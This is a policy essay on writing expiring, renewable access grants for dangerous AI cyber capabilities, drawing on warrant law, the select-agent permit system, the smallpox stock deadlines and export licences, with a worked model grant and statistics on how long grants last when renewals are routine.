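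About one application in twenty succeeded only on a later submission, so some judges sent requests back rather than approving everything automatically. Approval rates could differ by 15 or 20 percentage points between judges in the same district, and some judges took seven times as long as their colleagues. This suggests that a careful reviewer makes a difference, but also that an applicant's chances depend partly on which judge is on duty.

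A warrant requirement may also discourage officers from submitting weak requests, because they have to write down a place, a crime and a reason under oath. The Utah figures can't measure this effect because they include only the requests that officers submitted.

### Why computers strain the rule

In a physical search, the description of the things to be seized also limits where officers can look. If they are looking for a stolen television, they have no reason to open a desk drawer. On a computer, an incriminating spreadsheet could have any name and be in any folder, so officers usually get to look through everything. Under the plain view doctrine, they may also use evidence of other crimes that they come across, which on a computer could be almost anything.

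In 2004 federal agents had a warrant for the drug-test records of ten baseball players. They left with a computer directory that held results for hundreds of players and used it to pursue many players beyond those ten. An appeals court later upheld orders to return the extra records.

Digital searches also weaken time limits. Under the federal rules, officers must carry out a search within 14 days of getting the warrant. For computers, the deadline applies only to seizing the machine or copying its contents. Reading the copy afterward can take months or years.

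*United States v. Ganias* shows how investigators can keep a copy and later search it for something else. In November 2003 army investigators copied everything on three computers belonging to Stavros Ganias, a Connecticut accountant, though their warrant covered only records about two of his clients. By the end of 2004 they had picked out the relevant files, but they kept the rest, and one agent later testified that they regarded the copies as the government's property. By then tax investigators suspected Ganias too, and in April 2006 they got a second warrant to search the old copies for his own accounts. Ganias had since changed the original files, so this evidence existed only because the government had kept everything.

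The second warrant was precise, but it allowed a search of files that investigators should arguably have deleted. In 2014 a three-judge appeals panel ruled that the government had violated the Fourth Amendment by keeping them and threw out the evidence. In 2016 the full court reversed that decision and upheld Ganias's conviction for tax evasion, without ruling on whether keeping the files was lawful. It relied on the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence from a flawed search if the officers reasonably believed that their warrant was valid.

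### Chatrie: a warrant that police narrowed themselves

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, but cameras and witnesses suggested that the robber had been using a phone. They got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about every phone in a certain area at a certain time. Google held such data for users who had turned on its Location History feature.

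The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes the warrant's three steps:

1. Google gave police anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. There were 19.
2. Police chose nine of the 19. Google then supplied two hours of anonymous data on their movements, including outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google provided their names, email addresses and phone numbers. One was Okello Chatrie.

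The first step had clear limits on place and time. For the second and third, the warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list by comparing it with what they knew about the crime. According to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurring opinion, police first asked for the further data and account details of all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even among the nine, the data showed three people travelling to or from places such as homes, a school and a hospital.

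On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled, 6 to 3, that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The majority held that even a brief look at someone's movements can reveal private matters, rejecting the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was precise enough, and left that question to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that had heard the case before.

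Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful. Quoting *Berger*, she wrote that the warrant gave officers a "roving commission" to collect more data without justifying it to a judge. Kerr (2026), a law professor at Stanford, supported the government in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* and argued that limits on time and space made the first step precise enough. But even he considered it unclear whether the second step, when the police rather than the judge began to choose what to collect, was legal.

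As of early December, no Fourth Circuit ruling on the matter had been reported. In October the court scheduled a new hearing, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). Reason's *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that the court is now focusing on the warrant.

The day after *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court set aside two other geofence rulings so that lower courts could reconsider them (Mealey's, *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union want judges to go further. *We're Asking the Ninth Circuit to Hold Reverse Location Warrants Categorically Unconstitutional* (Crocker, 2026) describes their November brief against "tower dumps", in which phone companies hand over location data on every phone in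 an area. On their view, no wording could make such a warrant precise, because it starts with everyone who was nearby rather than with a suspect.

Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the ruling. The trial judge found that the warrant "plainly violates" the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts the same result.

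A technical change did more than any court to stop these searches at Google. The company received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer warrants for the data. Police can still ask for location data from other companies that collect it.

### How well does the comparison fit AI grants?

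Permission to use a dangerous AI capability is more like a wiretap order than a warrant to search a house, because, like a wiretap order, it lets someone use a powerful tool repeatedly for weeks. In the earlier example, the hospital's network corresponds to the tapped phone, and the 30 days of permission correspond to the 30-day wiretap order.

The cybersecurity programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic have a serious gap by the standards of *Berger*. The Supreme Court thought the two months New York allowed on one showing of cause was too long, and neither company publishes any end date for its approvals. Their published terms also don't require customers to stop once they have made the repairs they set out to make, or to report results to keep their access.

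The requirement to describe the "things to be seized" is harder to apply to AI permissions. An officer looking for a stolen ledger can describe it in advance, but the hospital's engineers use the model because they don't know which flaws their network has. They can specify which systems they will scan and what they will do with the results, but not what the results will be. Particularity can therefore limit which systems the model scans better than it can limit what the model finds.

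AI developers have one advantage over judges because their servers check every request as it arrives. A judge who signs a search warrant is not there during the search, and usually learns what officers took only afterwards. A developer's server can leave the customer no discretion over which account, model and dates are allowed, which is closer to the ideal in *Marron* than most police searches get. It has much less control over the customer's purposes and targets.

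The comparison is weaker on whom the rule protects. A warrant lets the state search someone who would refuse, and the Fourth Amendment protects that person from the state. The hospital is a private body scanning its own network, so it doesn't need to override anyone's refusal. The people at risk are outsiders, such as the supplier whose billing server an engineer might attack. The amendment gives them no rights against the hospital or the developer, because it restrains only the government. Computer crime laws and contracts may protect them, but neither requires anyone to consider their interests before the developer approves a grant. If the police used the same model to break into a suspect's phone, they would generally need a warrant as well as the developer's permission.

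A developer also lacks a judge's independence, because it earns money from the customers it approves. But it has a reason to refuse that a judge lacks, since a customer's attack could bring lawsuits and new regulation. It is hard to say which motive is stronger, and it probably depends on the size of the customer. The joint government review for Anthropic's most sensitive tier adds a second opinion, though officials who want stronger national defences may also lean towards approval.

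Independence doesn't ensure careful review. Utah's judges had no stake in the searches they approved, but half of their reviews took three minutes or less. In *Chatrie*, Google held the police to a shorter list, although the warrant a judge had already signed didn't require one. An AI developer similarly stands between the user and the capability, and it knows more about its model than a judge would. But unlike the police in *Chatrie*, its users may be paying customers, which would give the developer a financial stake in approving their requests.

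The last difference is what happens after a violation. Courts can exclude evidence from an unlawful search, which deters police because they usually need a court to convict anyone. The good-faith exception has weakened this deterrent, as it did in Ganias's case, but officers still have a reason to stay within their warrant. An engineer who uses the model to find a flaw in a supplier's server can exploit or sell it without going to court. The developer can cut off the hospital's access, and the supplier can sue if it ever finds out, but the engineer will still know about the flaw.

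## Do expiring permits work for other dangerous materials?

Expiring permits partly work for other dangerous materials. US laboratories do give up their permits to hold dangerous pathogens, but few of the permits end just because a date has passed. The time limit on the last smallpox stocks has failed repeatedly since 1999, while the limit on where they may be kept has held. Export licences usually end on schedule, but the buyer keeps the goods after that.

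### How a laboratory gets a permit

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates US laboratories that hold "select agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins such as the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the program. According to eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*, each registration covers one location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. Officials must also approve each person who handles the agents, so the permit sets all five limits that make up the scope of an AI grant.

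1. Application: the laboratory lists the agents, the people, the work and the rooms.
2. Background check: the FBI searches its records for anything that legally bars a person from access, such as a serious conviction or illegal drug use. An approval lasts three years.
3. Inspection: officials visit before they issue the registration, and can return unannounced.
4. Amendment: the laboratory needs approval before it adds a room, an agent or a new line of work.
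5. Renewal: officials inspect the whole facility again, typically every three years, and decide whether to continue the registration.

Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the laboratory decides which of its staff have a "legitimate need" for access, and the FBI doesn't judge that need. In 2024 the FBI's check stopped 18 people, while the program granted 4,210 approvals.

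A background check also can't predict what an approved person will do. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines and had authorised access to the bacteria.

### How often do these permits end?

The latest figures the CDC had published by July 2026 are for 2024. At the end of that year, 230 laboratories and other organisations were registered and 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents. Officials carried out 196 inspections during the year.

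| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered at year end | 226 | 230 |
| New registrations | 0 | 7 |
| Renewals approved | 127 | 21 |
| Withdrawals by the holder | 7 | 3 |
| Revocations | 1 | 0 |
| Losses reported to the FBI | 10 | 9 |
| Finds outside registered rooms or inventory | 5 | 2 |

Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations withdrew, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. An average of roughly 260 were registered in those years, which gives:

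share withdrawing each year = 10.5 ÷ 260 ≈ 4%

At that rate, the average registration would last about 25 years. About 88% of registrations survive each three-year term, by the formula used earlier for expiring laws. The three-year limit therefore doesn't make these permits short-lived.

Expiry doesn't seem to end many registrations directly either. The program's annual reports count withdrawals and revocations, but have no category for registrations that lapsed without renewal. The registrants that withdrew in 2023 and 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. An approaching renewal may have prompted some of them to reconsider that need, as anniversaries seem to have prompted US presidents to reconsider declared emergencies. The reports can't be used to test this because they don't show how close each withdrawal was to its renewal date.

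The program seems to do better at preventing scope creep. Over the two years, officials approved 187 amendments that added a line of work and 185 that removed one. If laboratories only accumulated permissions, we would expect far more additions than removals. This measure is imperfect because officials also approved 1,158 changes to existing lines of work, some of which may have widened them. The reports also omit the number of amendments that officials refused.

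A laboratory that wants to withdraw must prove with documents that it has destroyed all its select agents or transferred them to another registered holder. Officials may inspect the laboratory before they approve its withdrawal. The AI programmes described earlier publish no similar procedure for a customer's saved results.

### What do inspections miss?

Most of the reported losses were paperwork errors. In 2024, nobody reported a theft. One laboratory recovered what it had lost, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors, such as failing to update the inventory after using up a sample. The Federal Select Agent Program gave a similar explanation for eight of the ten losses in 2023.

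The more worrying cases involve material that nobody knew was there. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had been shipping live anthrax for more than a decade. Staff believed they had killed the spores. Nearly 200 laboratories received material from the faulty batches. Years of inspections had not uncovered the problem.

Most reported accidents also happen outside the permit system. In 2024, laboratories reported 273 releases, which are incidents where a worker may have been exposed or an agent escaped containment. Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of them. Many of these are diagnostic laboratories that learn what a patient's sample contains only after staff have handled it. None of the releases made anyone ill.

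Inspection also depends on a functioning government. Some inspection reports were late in 2025, nearly all because of the government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Publication of the 2025 FSAP Inspection Report Processing Annual Summary*.

### The smallpox deadline that kept moving

Smallpox killed millions of people a year before a vaccination campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicated it in the 1970s. The last person to die of it was Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who caught it in 1978, probably from a laboratory in the building where she worked. WHO then persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples of the virus, called variola, or send them to one of two sites, which are now the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia.

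The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member countries vote, has tried several times to set an end date for these last stocks.

| Year | What the Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks by mid-1999 |
| 1999 | Keep them temporarily, until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them for further research, and review the matter by 2005 |
| 2007 | Hold a major review in 2010, for debate in 2011 |
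| 2011 | Return to the question in three years |
| 2014 | No agreement on a date |
| 2024 | Keep them, and review the matter in 2029 or sooner |

The dates gradually became weaker. The 1996 date was for destroying the virus, while the 1999 resolution allowed it to be kept "up to, but not later than, 2002", according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000). Since 2002 the Assembly has set dates only for its next discussion, so missing one does not affect whether the virus is kept.

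According to WHO, five of the nine experts advising it in 1999 wanted to destroy the smallpox stocks that June, two wanted to destroy them eventually, and two wanted to keep them. But the United States and Russia, which held the virus, resisted. In 2011 both wanted to wait another five years before discussing a date, while many other countries wanted the stocks destroyed as soon as possible, according to Medical Xpress' *WHO puts back decision on smallpox virus samples* (2011). The two sides compromised on the three-year delay.

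The reasons for keeping the virus have changed too. In 2002 the Assembly noted that the research would not be finished by the deadline (WHO, *Smallpox eradication*, 2002), and a US official told delegates that the September 11 attacks had made the work necessary. The Assembly wanted the research to be "time-limited", but every live-virus project approved for 2013 and 2014 extended an earlier one, according to WHO. By 2019 WHO's advisers saw little further need for live virus except to develop antiviral drugs, according to People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication*. Mpox, a related disease, spread around the world from 2022 and provided a new reason to keep the virus.

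Some of these extensions were probably justified. The research contributed to tecovirimat, an antiviral that the United States approved for smallpox in 2018, and in 2024 member countries agreed that the research had helped in mpox emergencies, according to WHO. But two large trials found in 2024 that the drug did not heal mpox patients' lesions any faster. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* gives further work on smallpox and mpox as the purpose of the latest retention. That work has no obvious end, since researchers can always look for a better drug.

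WHO's deadline was also weaker than an expiring laboratory registration because WHO could not enforce it. Keeping a pathogen becomes a crime when a laboratory's registration runs out, but the two governments could have kept the virus in their freezers past the deadline until they chose to destroy it. They also had a reasonable argument for delay, because they could destroy the stocks later but could not easily undo the destruction.

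A three-year permit would not have solved this. Variola is a select agent, so the Atlanta laboratory needs a US registration as well as WHO's permission. The laboratory must renew that registration like any other registered laboratory, and it still holds the virus.

### The vials in Bethesda

The place limit has lasted much better. WHO inspects both sites every two years. According to WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*, its inspectors visited VECTOR in November 2025 and Atlanta in April and May 2026. WHO (2026) reported that they found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction.

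But inspectors can check only the stocks they know about. On 1 July 2014, scientists clearing out a Food and Drug Administration cold-storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials labelled as variola. The vials probably dated from the 1950s, when no rule prevented a laboratory from keeping them. The CDC grew live virus from two of them and later destroyed all six while WHO officials watched.

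The vials had survived for about 30 years after stocks were consolidated. An earlier deadline would have made no difference, because nobody knew the vials existed. Nearly ten years after the find, US officials proposed a specific duty to report such discoveries (Federal Register, 2024).

### What happens after an export licence expires?

The Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It used the same system to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026. An ordinary licence usually lasts four years and names the buyer and the end user. When it expires, the exporter must stop shipping under it, but machines already delivered keep working. Only a check after delivery can show whether they are still where they should be.

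Such checks have been rare. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the department had approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern over three years and completed checks after delivery on 428 of them, or about 6%. During these visits, officials often did not check whether the licence's conditions were being met, and some end users did not know them. The department has since expanded its checks to more than 1,500 a year, but that total includes checks made before approval and checks on goods that needed no licence, so it can't be compared directly with the 6%.

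For a long time China's government delayed many of the checks. In October 2022 the department announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the company would go on a warning list, and after another 60 days it could lose access to most US technology. China began to allow more checks, and that December the department took more than 20 Chinese companies off the warning list. The threat probably worked because delays, which had mostly favoured the buyer, could now harm it.

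Licences also don't cover everyone who might pass the goods on. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* reports that US agencies sold surplus export-controlled laboratory equipment to apparent resellers from 2022 to 2025. A sale inside the United States generally needs no export licence, so the sales process did not require anyone to name the final user.

### Why might a laboratory give up a permit when a government keeps a power?

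A laboratory pays to keep its registration even if it does no work under it, because it must maintain security, keep an inventory, train staff and prepare for inspections. Continuing a wiretap is also expensive, but renewing a presidential emergency declaration or keeping an unused AI grant, like the hospital's in the earlier example, costs almost nothing.

How much activity a permission covers probably matters too. If one university out of 230 registered organisations stops working on plague, others can continue. When a surveillance law lapses, a whole programme may stop, and officials can warn that the country will be less safe. The two smallpox repositories are more like the surveillance law, because if both destroyed their stocks, nobody could lawfully do the research.

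An outside regulator may also be more willing to refuse. The Select Agent Program earns nothing from the laboratories it approves and can close one without losing any power itself. But it is not entirely independent. The GAO found in 2017 that both agencies that run the program also run laboratories it regulates, although the Department of Agriculture leads inspections of CDC laboratories to reduce this conflict of interest.

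The default matters most when the holder would rather do nothing. For example, a hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample must report it and then either register, transfer the sample or destroy it, so it can't put off the decision by leaving the sample in a freezer.

The evidence for all four explanations is thin. Nobody appears to have compared how quickly permits and public powers end, and a 4% yearly withdrawal rate is weak evidence that permits end quickly. Registrations might have fallen because research money ran out or laboratories merged, regardless of the rules. The smallpox case differs from an ordinary registration in all four respects, so it can't show which one made the deadline fail.

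### How is an AI capability different from a vial?

An inspector can compare the vials in a freezer with a list. This check can miss copies, because a scientist can grow a new culture from a tiny amount of bacteria or virus without leaving a gap on the shelf. But the copy is still a physical object that has to be stored somewhere, and the laboratory must account for it before withdrawing.

Ending a customer's access to an AI model on the developer's servers is easier than closing a laboratory, because the customer has no materials to return. But the customer can't prove that it has deleted the answers it saved from the model, whereas a laboratory can show an inspector an empty freezer.

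Biology has a version of this problem. Scientists published the genetic sequence of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, in the 1990s, and the Select Agent Program does not control sequence data. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. If someone could do the same with variola, destroying the stocks in Atlanta and Siberia would not guarantee that the virus was gone.

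Patching a software flaw is the nearest equivalent to destroying the vial. Once the hospital has patched its network, an old list of its flaws is of little use against it, and the developer could ask for evidence of the patches when the grant ends. Others who run the same software would also have to patch it. An AI-generated design for a more dangerous pathogen has no comparable fix, because nobody can make people immune to the pathogen by a set date.

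## How should an AI access grant be written, and what do strict limits cost?

An AI access grant should expire by default and require new evidence for each renewal, and software should enforce every limit it can. A short term does little on its own, because a reviewer who approves nearly every renewal can turn a 90-day grant into one that lasts for years. Strict limits also place a burden on legitimate users, mostly defenders and outside evaluators.

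### A model grant

Suppose a regional electricity company wants to use a restricted model to find flaws in its own systems. The developer could offer this grant:

| Clause | Terms | Can software enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Six named engineers, each with a separate account and hardware key. The developer must approve any replacement. | Yes, though it can't tell who is at the keyboard |
| Model | One named version. A stronger model needs a new grant. | Yes |
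| Tasks | Finding flaws, writing repairs and testing them. The model may build an attack only to confirm a flaw, and only inside the developer's tools. | Partly. The tools can contain attack code, but filters may misjudge a request |
| Targets | The 40 systems on an attached list. The company has proved that it controls each one and has written permission from any other owner. For equipment that runs the grid, engineers test an isolated copy. | Yes, if the model reaches targets only through the developer's tools |
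| Network | Two addresses reserved for the security office, with no remote logins. | Yes for the addresses. The company has to block remote logins |
| Term | 90 days, from 1 March to 29 May 2027. Credentials last an hour and never outlast the grant. | Yes |
| Logging | The developer records every user, request and target, and keeps the log for a year. The company can read its own log. | Yes |
| Early end | Access stops if a user tries an unlisted target or shares an account, if nobody uses the model for 30 days, or when the work is finished. The company reports staff departures within 24 hours. | Partly. Software can detect unlisted targets and disuse, but not finished work or an unreported departure |
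| Saved outputs | Engineers keep flaw reports in one encrypted store and delete each report within 30 days of the repair. They tell software makers about flaws that affect other customers. When the grant ends, one named manager keeps the list of unrepaired flaws. | No |
| Renewal | The company applies at least 21 days before the end. If nobody approves, the grant ends. After three renewals the company must apply again as a new customer. | Partly. Software can enforce the dates but can't judge the evidence |

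To renew, the company would have to provide:

- the number of flaws its engineers found and the number they repaired
- a list of the remaining work, with an expected finish date
- the users and targets it no longer needs
- the reason the public version of the model can't do the remaining work
- a check of a sample of the log by someone outside the security team.

A renewal could remove users and targets but not add them. To add a system, the company would need a separate amendment.

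The grant should also say that the company has no right to renewal. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyses a different kind of permission, government approval for developers to build and release models. It considers legal challenges over due process a negligible risk there, but still advises regulators to define what an approval entitles a developer to and when that entitlement begins. The same advice applies to a customer's grant, particularly if a government office decides on renewals. US law can entitle people to notice and a hearing before the government takes away a benefit they have a legitimate claim to, but merely hoping for renewal doesn't create such a claim.

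### How long would a 90-day grant last?

The formula used earlier for expiring laws also applies to grants. If a reviewer approves each renewal with probability p, whether or not the company still needs the model, then on average:

number of terms = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

| Chance of each renewal | Average number of terms | Average life of a 90-day grant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 months |
| 80% | 5 | 1.2 years |
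| 90% | 10 | 2.5 years |
| 95% | 20 | 4.9 years |
| 98% | 50 | 12.3 years |

A 98% approval rate for renewals is plausible, since Utah's judges eventually approved that share of warrant applications. At that rate, a grant has a 67% chance of its first 20 renewals all being approved, a period of about five years.

Shortening the term doesn't solve this, because a reviewer with more requests to read may get less careful. With 45-day terms, the average life would fall to about six years if the reviewer still refused one request in 50, but it would return to 12.3 years if the reviewer refused only one in 100.

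To keep the average grant under two years, including renewals, a reviewer working with 90-day terms would have to refuse about one renewal in eight. A quota would force the reviewer to turn away companies that still needed the model, so the limit of three renewals in the model grant is a better method. The limit matters most where review is weakest, because it cuts the average from 50 terms to 3.9 when reviewers approve 98% of renewals but hardly changes it when they approve 50%.

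The time limit works only if someone properly examines the new application. If the same account manager approves it each year on the same evidence, the grant is effectively permanent and the renewal only adds a little paperwork.

### Who should decide on renewals?

The developer knows the most about its model and can read the logs, but it earns money when customers stay. Axios described selective access as a way for Anthropic and OpenAI to make money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them away from attackers, at a time when both companies were considering going public. A developer has some reason to refuse because it could be sued if a customer carries out an attack. But a large customer with a clean record brings certain income and is unlikely to attack, so the developer will probably approve.

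A government office earns nothing from the customer, but its officials would fear being blamed if they refused to renew an electricity company's grant and hackers then caused a blackout. They might also favour companies with political connections. Mark and Scher warn that administrative procedure may be too burdensome for AI, because agencies work much more slowly than the technology changes. If an office took four months to decide on a renewal, a 90-day grant would expire before it finished.

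An independent body could avoid some of these conflicts, depending on who pays it, but independence is hard to arrange. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most advanced AI models, would require large developers to hire outside auditors every year. It would bar the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay from depending on the result. But the developer would still choose the auditor, so auditors with a reputation for leniency might get more work.

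The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason to be careful. It would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether verifiers were independent, so its drafters evidently saw a risk that they wouldn't be.

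A regulator could assign reviewers to access grants at random and pay them from a flat fee on developers. The reviewers would have no reason to please anyone, but they would know less than the developer about the model and the customer.

The best arrangement seems to be for the developer to decide the first three renewals, using the evidence in the model grant, and for an independent reviewer to decide the yearly application. If 200 organisations held 90-day grants, there would be about 800 decisions a year, and the reviewer would make only about 200 of them. The developer should also publish its renewal rate, so that outsiders can at least ask why if it approves, say, 98% of requests.

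### Would the US bills make approvals expire?

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three main proposals on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act has the most developed rules on end dates, but they apply to government restrictions, not to permissions. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

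The July text would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", for example by helping someone make a weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The restriction would work in stages:

1. Provisional order: the secretary could act on a preliminary judgement. The order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the secretary could not issue another like it unless the facts had materially changed.
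2. Hearing: the developer would have ten days to request one, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The government would have to show that the evidence supported the order.
3. Final order: this would require a written finding and would lapse after 90 days.
4. Renewal: each renewal could last up to 90 days and would need a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal".

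The secretary would have to publish each renewal, with redactions where necessary, and send it to Congress within three days. The developer could challenge it in court. An order could apply to particular people, purposes or channels of access, and would have to describe the source of the danger "with reasonable particularity", much as a warrant must describe its target.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that this would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A directive with no end date, like the one Anthropic received in June, would therefore be unenforceable if it relied on those grounds. Officials might still present a similar directive as an ordinary export control.

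If nobody acted, the restriction would end and the developer could offer the model again. That default protects developers from a government that forgets to lift an order. A grant for a dangerous capability needs the opposite default, where access ends if nobody acts, because the risk is that everyone forgets to withdraw it. The bill's renewal rule would still suit such a grant well, since it prevents a reviewer from relying on last quarter's reasons.

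The bill does little to limit permissions. Large developers would have to renew their registration every year, but only by paying a fee and providing details such as their addresses, owners and contacts. Renewal would not involve reassessing whether their models were safe. A verification organisation's licence would have no stated end date, and neither would the act itself.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft would override state AI laws for three years. The July text would have overridden state laws on several subjects with no end date. By December a revised version would no longer override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

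According to Transformer, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is unclear whether approvals under either would expire. Like the FRONTIER Act, both are mainly about developers and their models, so an electricity company's grant would probably still depend on its contract.

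### What if access ends during an attack?

If hackers broke into the electricity company on 28 May, the day before its grant ends, its engineers would lose the model when they most needed it. Other customers could have faced a similar problem in June 2026, when the government's directive led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for every customer for two weeks.

A short grace period would help. The company could report an incident and automatically get seven more days, once per grant, with the same users and targets. This would make the end date less certain. A company that had missed its renewal deadline might exaggerate a minor incident, and an attacker who had stolen a credential would have another week to use it. The developer could reduce abuse by asking for an incident report afterwards and counting a false report against the company's next application.

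The developer should also spread end dates across the year. If every electricity company's grant ended on 31 December, reviewers would receive all the renewal requests during the holidays, and they would probably either approve them all or leave part of the power sector without access. With 200 grants and staggered dates, they would make about three decisions each working day. But a stricter policy would take up to 90 days to reach every customer, unless the developer revoked grants early.

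### Small organisations

A large bank can assign someone to manage renewals, but a rural electricity cooperative may have one person looking after all its computers. If each renewal took ten hours, four renewals a year would take that person a full working week. Strict rules could therefore leave the model mostly with organisations that already have good security.

The simplest remedy is a lower tier that needs no renewal. When its grant ended, the cooperative could still use the public version of the model or a service that scans its code and returns only repairs. It could no longer confirm whether a flaw was exploitable, so it might fix harmless flaws before a serious one.

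Alternatively, a trade association could hold one grant and scan the systems of many small members. This would spread the paperwork across the members and let the association hire specialists. But the association would hold a list of unrepaired flaws in dozens of electricity networks, which would make it an attractive target for attackers.

### Outside evaluators need a minimum period

People who test models for dangerous capabilities usually lose access too soon. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI states that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues' *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that outside evaluators got only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

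In one to three weeks, evaluators can try standard prompts and public tests, which often reveal only obvious problems. They usually lack time to design new tests or rerun ones that failed. They may then miss a dangerous capability, and the developer may release the model relying on their report. Evaluators may also overestimate a danger because they didn't have time to repeat a result, which a longer evaluation can correct.

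The time needed probably depends on the work. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, found that limited access often holds back research and that the kind of access researchers need varies greatly by field.

An evaluator's grant should therefore have a minimum length as well as an end date. The 20 days could start when the evaluator's account first works, and restart if the developer substantially changes the model. Evaluators could also keep access to a fixed copy of the model after its release so that others could check their results.

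Giving evaluators a few more weeks of access would take up developers' staff time and might delay releases. It would also increase the security risk, because evaluators sometimes use versions without the usual safeguards, and a malicious evaluator could use one to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person needs, and a record of what everyone did. With those in place, the extra weeks seem well worth it to find a dangerous capability before release.

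### Companies that choose which defenders get help

Axios reported that by June 2026 organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that security companies were rushing to get the most capable models into their products. A security company with Mythos Preview may be able to offer services that its competitors can't match.

Expiring grants would increase the developer's power over these companies. The developer decides only once whether to give an open-ended approval, but with 90-day terms it could threaten a customer's business four times a year, perhaps after the customer had criticised it or started working with a rival. The customer might keep quiet about a problem with the model for fear of losing access.

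The developer could publish its criteria, give written reasons for each refusal, and let customers appeal to the independent reviewer. Customers could keep their access during an appeal unless the developer suspected misuse. These steps would slow decisions and remove some useful discretion, because it would be harder to turn down an applicant who met every rule but still seemed suspicious. Attackers could also use the published criteria to learn what to fake.

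### Do limits matter once anyone can download a similar model?

Time and place limits matter much less for capabilities that an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, already has. An attacker can run such a model without a grant, a log or an end date. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. The open-weight Kimi K2.7 reproduced the Fable 5 exploit in Anthropic's June tests, but reproducing a single technique doesn't show that Kimi could match Mythos 5 on harder work.

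Restricting a model therefore mainly gives defenders time. If open-weight models were six months behind, for example, restricting a capability would be worthwhile for about two 90-day terms. Defenders would have to find and repair flaws in their systems within that period, which is a reason to approve them quickly. A grant routinely renewed for 12 years would continue long after the reason for its limits had gone.

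But developers keep releasing stronger models, so the gap moves forward instead of closing. This is why the model grant names one version. At each renewal, the reviewer could check whether an open-weight model can now do the same work. If so, the developer could move the old model to a lower tier with fewer conditions and keep the strict terms for its newest model.

Some clauses would matter even if the gap disappeared. A list of unrepaired flaws in an electricity network is dangerous whichever model produced it, so the duties on saved outputs should stay. The target list would be less useful, because an engineer who wanted to attack a supplier could use an open-weight model at home. But the target list would still prevent mistakes and stop the developer's own model from being used in an attack.

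Open-weight models also make overly strict terms riskier. A company that finds renewal too much trouble may download a slightly weaker model and run it on its own machines. Its engineers could then scan anything they liked, and no developer could log their use or revoke their access.

The case for strict limits is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Wide access for cyber defenders has a large benefit because a few months' head start lets thousands of organisations repair their software before attackers catch up. In biology, far fewer people need a model's help with dangerous pathogens to do protective work, and a few months is rarely enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.
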